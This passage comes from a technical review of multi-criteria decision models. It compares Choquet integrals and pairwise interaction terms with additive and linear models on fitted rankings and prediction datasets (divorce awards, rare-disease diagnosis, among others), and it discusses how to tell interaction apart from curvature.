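The result for birds is uncertain, because a separate experiment in the same paper gives 54.6% for all 200 species. The gains on styles and places are substantial, but interaction terms do not explain them. When Kazmierczak and colleagues added pairwise terms to a places model that already had softmax weights, accuracy stayed about the same. A model with pairwise terms but no softmax reached only 57%. The accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from forcing the weights to be positive and sum to 1.

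Pairwise terms helped make the intermediate scores easier to interpret when combined with a penalty on interactions. The weights also let users remove a concept after training. In a test where most waterbirds in the training images had a water background, removing the background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47% to 68%. However, positive weights rule out explanations based on a concept's absence, such as that an image shows a car because no ears are visible.

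### Sorting options into categories

Some decisions only require sorting options into categories, such as accept or reject. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, a 2023 thesis, studies a model in which each criterion has a threshold that separates good levels from bad ones. The model accepts an option if it is good on a sufficient group of criteria.

The analyst can ask whether an option that is good on one group of criteria and bad on the rest is acceptable. If so, every group containing that one is also sufficient; if not, every group contained in it is also insufficient. Asking about groups of intermediate size therefore settles many cases at once. To find the limit between good and bad levels on a criterion, the analyst fixes the other criteria so that this one decides the outcome, then repeatedly halves the range of possible levels.

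There are 168 possible accept-or-reject rules with four criteria and about 2.4 trillion with seven. A questioning method based on a theorem by Georges Hansel needs at most 35 questions to find the right rule for six criteria and at most 462 for ten, which is more than anyone would answer. Information about importance can reduce the number sharply. In one example with ten criteria, seven questions were enough once the decision maker had ranked the criteria by importance.

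When direct questions are too tiring, the analyst can infer the rule from past decisions. If the model uses a capacity μ and a threshold λ, each accepted group A of criteria gives μ(A) ≥ λ and each rejected group gives μ(A) < λ, so the problem is again linear. The thesis enumerates the rules to find how complex the capacity must be. Additive weights can represent every rule with up to three criteria and 150 of the 168 rules with four, but only 3.1% of the 7.8 million rules with six.

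Adding interactions between pairs makes a large difference. With six criteria, only 145,502 rules, or 1.9%, need interactions among three criteria. These percentages count every logically possible rule once, but real decision makers may use simple rules much more often, so additive weights could fit far more than 3% of actual decisions.

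## Evidence on whether interaction terms improve on additive models

An interaction model can improve on an additive one by fitting rankings that the additive model cannot fit, by predicting new judgements more accurately, or by having interaction terms that describe how the decision maker combines criteria. A model that can fit almost any ranking may still predict badly, and even when it predicts well, its interaction terms may misrepresent the reasons for a preference. On real data, interaction terms usually reduce prediction errors by a few percentage points, and sometimes not at all. Curved value functions can also account for much of the advantage over a weighted mean.

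### How many rankings each model can fit

For a 2012 workshop paper, Patrick Meyer and Marc Pirlot gave a few imaginary options random scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion, put the options in a random order, and used linear programming to check whether the additive model and the Choquet integral could each reproduce that order. They tried all 720 orders for each of 50 sets of six options, and 3,000 random orders for each set of ten. The additive model could use any value functions that never fall as a score rises, whereas the Choquet integral had to use the random scores as they were.

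The last four columns show the percentage of orders that each model could reproduce:

| Options | Criteria | Orders that violate dominance | Additive, any curves | Additive, three straight pieces per curve | Pairwise Choquet | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 74.2% | 25.4% | 17.7% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 19.0% | 80.9% | 72.5% | 63.4% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 6 | 41.9% | 56.9% | 24.9% | 15.1% | 0.7% |
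| 10 | 8 | 19.0% | 79.7% | 56.0% | 42.9% | 3.9% |

The pairwise Choquet integral fits far more orders than the weighted mean, but additive models with curves fit more still. With six criteria, the additive model with three straight pieces per curve fits more orders than the pairwise Choquet integral even though it has fewer free parameters (17 versus 20). For ten options and six criteria, allowing interactions among three criteria raises the share of orders the Choquet integral fits from 15.1% to 26.8%, which is still less than half the share for the additive model with free curves.

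No model that respects dominance can fit an order that ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it. Of the remaining orders in the table, the additive model with free curves fits about 98% or more. When this model fits well, the analyst therefore learns almost nothing about how the decision maker thinks.

In every setting, at most 0.03% of the orders fit a pairwise Choquet integral but no additive model. The share is this small mainly because random orders rarely contain a reversal like the school's, where the preference between two students changes with a mark they share. Meyer and Pirlot therefore ran a second experiment in which every order contained such a reversal, so no additive model could fit. With six criteria, the pairwise Choquet integral fitted 13.0% of these orders when there were six options and 3.5% when there were ten. They warn that their procedure does not sample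 such preferences evenly, so these rates are only a rough guide.

The comparison also favours the additive model, since only that model could adjust its value functions. Bouyssou and colleagues show that this freedom makes the Choquet integral harder to refute. Two comparisons can be enough when the scores are fixed, but their three-attribute counterexample needs eleven when the value functions are free. In a school version of the counterexample, two students have the same mathematics mark but different marks in physics and literature, and the school's preference between them switches each time the shared mark rises, through eleven levels. The four physics and literature scores divide the mathematics scale into at most five intervals, so at least three successive levels lie in the same interval. Within an interval, the difference between the students' overall scores is a linear function of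 the mathematics score, so it cannot change sign twice. An additive model already fails at the second level, where the preference first switches.

### Predictions on standard datasets

Fitting rankings matters less if the model cannot predict new ones. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monotone Nonlinear Models using the Choquet Integral*, tested choquistic regression on nine datasets. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into the probability of a positive outcome, such as an applicant being suitable for a job. Choquistic regression replaces the weighted sum with a Choquet integral.

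Logistic regression has no curved value functions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of interaction from that of curvature. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019) made a more informative comparison on the same nine datasets in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*. They compared an additive model with curved value functions, a Choquet integral of scores on a fixed scale, and the same additive model with extra terms for pairs of criteria.

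The table gives the percentage of test cases that each model misclassified. The two models on the left are from 2012 and were trained on 80% of the cases, and the three on the right are from 2019.

| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Choquistic regression | Additive with curves | Choquet, fixed scale | Curves and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 120 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
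| Computer processors | 209 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 278–286 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| Fuel consumption | 392 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| Job applicants | 488 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Mammograms | 830–961 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Employee acceptance | 1,000 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| Lecturer ratings | 1,000 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
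| Car ratings | 1,728 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 |

Choquistic regression made fewer errors than logistic regression on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 0.3 percentage points for employee acceptance to 10.6 for cars, with a median of 2.0. When only 20% of the cases were used for training, logistic regression made fewer errors on processors. On three other datasets, it was also better at scoring positive cases above negative ones.

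The Choquet integral's advantage largely disappears once the additive model has curves. It makes fewer errors on five datasets and more on four, and its average error rate is only 0.3 points lower. But the model with both curves and pairwise interactions has the lowest error rate on all nine datasets, 0.8 to 4.0 points below the additive model's, with an average difference of 2.3 points. Interaction terms therefore seem to improve accuracy beyond what curves alone achieve.

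That gain is probably somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues report the most accurate variant of their method on each dataset, and there were more variants of the interaction model to choose from. Their Choquet integral was also at a disadvantage because it used the same form of value function for every criterion. Their error rates look surprisingly low. Liu and colleagues' models misclassify 12% to 17% of the employee acceptance cases when sorting them into three classes, whereas all six methods that Fallah Tehrani and colleagues tested misclassify at least 28% when sorting them into only two. Comparing results within each study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies.

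Choquistic regression gained most on the car dataset, which contains every combination of the levels of six attributes. The ratings come from a hierarchical expert model that rejects any car that has low safety or seats only two people. The strongest interaction Liu and colleagues found in this dataset, a synergy of 0.086 between passenger capacity and safety, agrees with that rule. But because a formula produced the ratings, they are weak evidence of how often people combine criteria in this way.

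Herin tested sparse Choquet models on four datasets: 488 job applicants, 216 cities, 209 processors and 398 cars. All the competing methods were versions of the Choquet integral, so there was no weighted mean to compare them with. The size of the fitted models is still informative:

| Dataset | Criteria | Non-zero coefficients, sparse model | Non-zero coefficients, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | 4 | 5.4 | 12.7 |
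| Cities | 5 | 6.1 | 23.3 |
| Processors | 6 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Fuel consumption | 7 | 7.7 | 55.8 |

These are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and the methods' test errors did not differ significantly. The sparse method does not penalise the coefficients of single criteria, so most of the coefficients it keeps are probably ordinary weights. That would leave about one interaction per model, and almost none for the processors. A weighted mean might have predicted almost as well.

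### Divorce awards

Herin's study of divorce cases does include linear models. French judges can order one spouse to pay the other a compensatory allowance if the divorce would leave them with unequal living standards. The law lists factors to consider, such as the length of the marriage and the spouses' health, but gives no formula. Herin predicted the award in 647 disputed cases from 2013, all with awards to the wife, using 25 variables that included the amounts requested and offered.

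The Choquet model allowed interactions among up to three variables, with a penalty to remove weak ones. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the actual award, averaged over five test sets:

| Model | All cases | Awards above €20,000 | Awards below €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, least squares | 39.0% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Linear, less sensitive to large errors | 34.6% | 26.4% | 32.6% |
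| Linear, less sensitive and with a penalty | 33.3% | 23.3% | 32.6% |
| Choquet, less sensitive and with a penalty | 31.8% | 23.3% | 27.2% |

Over all cases, the Choquet model improves on least squares by 7.2 points, but 5.7 of those come from the different error measure and the penalty, which a linear model can use too. Interactions account for the other 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation between test sets of about 2.5 points for both models.

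For large awards, the method removed every interaction and kept only two variables, the amounts requested and offered, so it returned the same model as the penalised linear method. For small awards, the Choquet model used ten variables and beat the best linear model by 2.9 points. This is the study's strongest result for interactions, but a lawyer could not use it directly because nobody knows before the judgement whether the award will be above or below €20,000.

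It is also unclear whether the gain comes from interaction between the variables. The linear models could not represent curved effects, so a Choquet integral may have fitted better by capturing diminishing returns. Judges may also think in proportions, adding 20% for a long marriage, for example, which makes the award a product of factors. An additive model of the logarithm of the award would therefore be a useful comparison.

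### Diagnosing a rare disease

Symptoms recorded as present or absent avoid the problem of curvature, because any value function with only two levels is a straight line. Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, used such data to detect activated PI3Kδ syndrome (APDS), a rare inherited immune disorder. Their model is a logistic regression with a term for every pair of symptoms, and its coefficients are Shapley values and interaction indices. The model does not have to be monotone, so an extra symptom can make the diagnosis less likely.

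The data came from the clinical notes of 222 patients at a Paris hospital, 29 with APDS and 193 without. Software found 2,563 different symptoms and other medical terms in the notes, so the pairwise model has about 3.3 million coefficients. A squared penalty keeps them small. The results are averages over five test sets:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Pairwise model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
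| Patients with APDS detected | 86.0% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Patients without APDS correctly excluded | 95.3% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 90.7% | 94.1% | 91.6% |
| Chance of scoring a patient with APDS above one without (AUC) | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

The pairwise model has the best balanced accuracy, but with only 29 cases, the difference in detection is about two patients. Logistic regression has a slightly higher AUC, which does not depend on the threshold between positive and negative. The interaction terms therefore did not improve the ranking of patients by risk, and the pairwise model's advantage in balanced accuracy may be due only to a threshold that happened to be better placed.

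Alsaidi and colleagues also tried their method on eight other datasets, with interactions among groups of every possible size. With the squared penalty, the version without interactions was the most accurate on three of them: banknotes, rice varieties and skin images. It made no errors on the banknotes and skin images, so interactions could not have improved its accuracy there. They also generated a dataset in which only pairs interacted. The most accurate version on that dataset included groups of up to four, so the version that predicts best does not reliably show which interactions are real.

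Of the 20 symptoms that contributed most to a positive diagnosis in the APDS model, a clinical expert recognised 18 as signs of the disease. One of the other two was tetanus, which appeared in the notes because they recorded vaccinations. Core signs such as an enlarged spleen and immunodeficiency had mostly negative interactions with other symptoms. This is plausible, since a doctor learns less from a second sign when the patient already has a strong one.

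Other interactions are harder to interpret. Pain and anaesthesia had positive interactions with many symptoms, which Alsaidi and colleagues suggest may reflect other illnesses or medical procedures. Fluid around the lungs, a recognised sign of APDS, counted against the diagnosis on its own but had positive interactions with pain and anaesthesia. Alsaidi and colleagues excluded interactions that were non-zero in fewer than 70% of the training sets, but this is a weak check, because a squared penalty rarely makes a coefficient exactly 0 and any two of the training sets share most of their patients. An expert can also find an explanation for many patterns after seeing the results. The review would be stricter if the expert predicted which interactions were positive and which were negative before seeing them.

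### Why simple linear models are hard to beat

An older argument gives a reason to expect the small gains from interaction terms in these studies. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even a linear model with equal weights often predicts outcomes, such as students' grades, better than experts do. If more of each criterion is always better, a weighted sum gives results close to those of most other formulas, and estimation error may cancel out what a more complicated model gains in realism. Dawes compared linear models mainly with human judgement, so his results do not measure the gains from interaction terms.

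Conjoint analysis provides more direct estimates. In these surveys, people rate bundles of attributes or choose among them, such as phones with different prices, screens and batteries. Researchers then divide the variance their model explains between the main effects of single attributes and the interactions among attributes. *Stated Choice Methods* (2000), a textbook by Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and Joffre Swait, gives typical shares of 70% to 90% for main effects and 5% to 15% for interactions between two attributes. Interactions among three or more attributes account for the rest.

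A strong interaction can account for a small share of the variance. Suppose a decision maker cares only about the lower of two scores, which is the strongest possible synergy between two criteria. If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed, the best linear formula still explains 75% of the variance, and the best additive formula that allows a curve for each score explains 80%. For the Choquet integral with the school's original capacity, the figures are 91% and 92%. The remaining 8% comes from interactions, which still produce a reversal between physics and literature that no additive model can represent.

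A linear formula that is accurate on average can also be wrong about the choices that matter most. For the decision maker who judges options by their lower score, the best linear formula is the average of the two scores minus 1/6. It gives a balanced option with scores of (0.4, 0.4) an overall score of 0.23 and a specialist with (1, 0) an overall score of 0.33, although the true scores are 0.4 and 0. Such comparisons may be uncommon among all possible options, but they are common on a shortlist, because the options left after removing dominated ones tend to be strong on one criterion and weak on another. The linear formula gives the same overall score to all options whose two scores add up to 1, so it explains none of the variance among them.

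### Telling interaction from curvature

An additive model with nonlinear value functions can rank that shortlist exactly as the decision maker does, even though the model has no interaction and the decision maker's preferences show the strongest possible synergy. This happens if each criterion's value equals its score up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 above that. For options whose two scores add up to 1, the values then sum to 0.5 plus the lower score, so the model ranks the options by their lower score, which is also the decision maker's ranking.

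Bouyssou and colleagues prove that a Choquet integral with free value functions can reproduce any ranking of options on two criteria, provided that no option dominates another, but an additive model can too. When the options are listed from worst to best on the first criterion, they run from best to worst on the second. Given any overall scores that produce the ranking, the first value function can supply each rise in score down the list, and the second can supply each fall. At every step, adding the same small amount to the first function's rise and the second function's fall leaves the overall scores unchanged and makes both functions strictly increasing in their own criterion. The ranking of a two-criterion shortlist without dominated options therefore cannot show whether the criteria interact, however many options it contains.

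Ignoring curvature can also create the appearance of interaction, as it did for the decision maker who averages the square roots of two attribute levels. With three or more criteria, an analyst can design a test that separates curvature from interaction. The analyst fits an additive model and an interaction model to the same preferences, allowing curved value functions in both, and holds out some pairs of questions for testing. Each question compares two options that share a level on one criterion, and the questions in a pair differ only in that level, for instance 18 in mathematics in one and 8 in the other. An additive model predicts the same preference in both questions, whatever the shape of its value functions. An interaction model has to predict which preferences will switch, and in which direction. Dividing a dataset at random, as all the studies above did, leaves few such pairs in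 the test data, so a model can score well without predicting any reversal correctly.

People also contradict themselves by mistake, so some answers will switch even if the criteria do not interact. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, two answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The analyst can estimate this rate by repeating a few questions unchanged. The direction of the switches is a second check, because random mistakes are equally likely to go either way. If eight preferences switch, the chance that all eight would go in the direction the interaction model predicted by random mistakes alone is 1 in 256.
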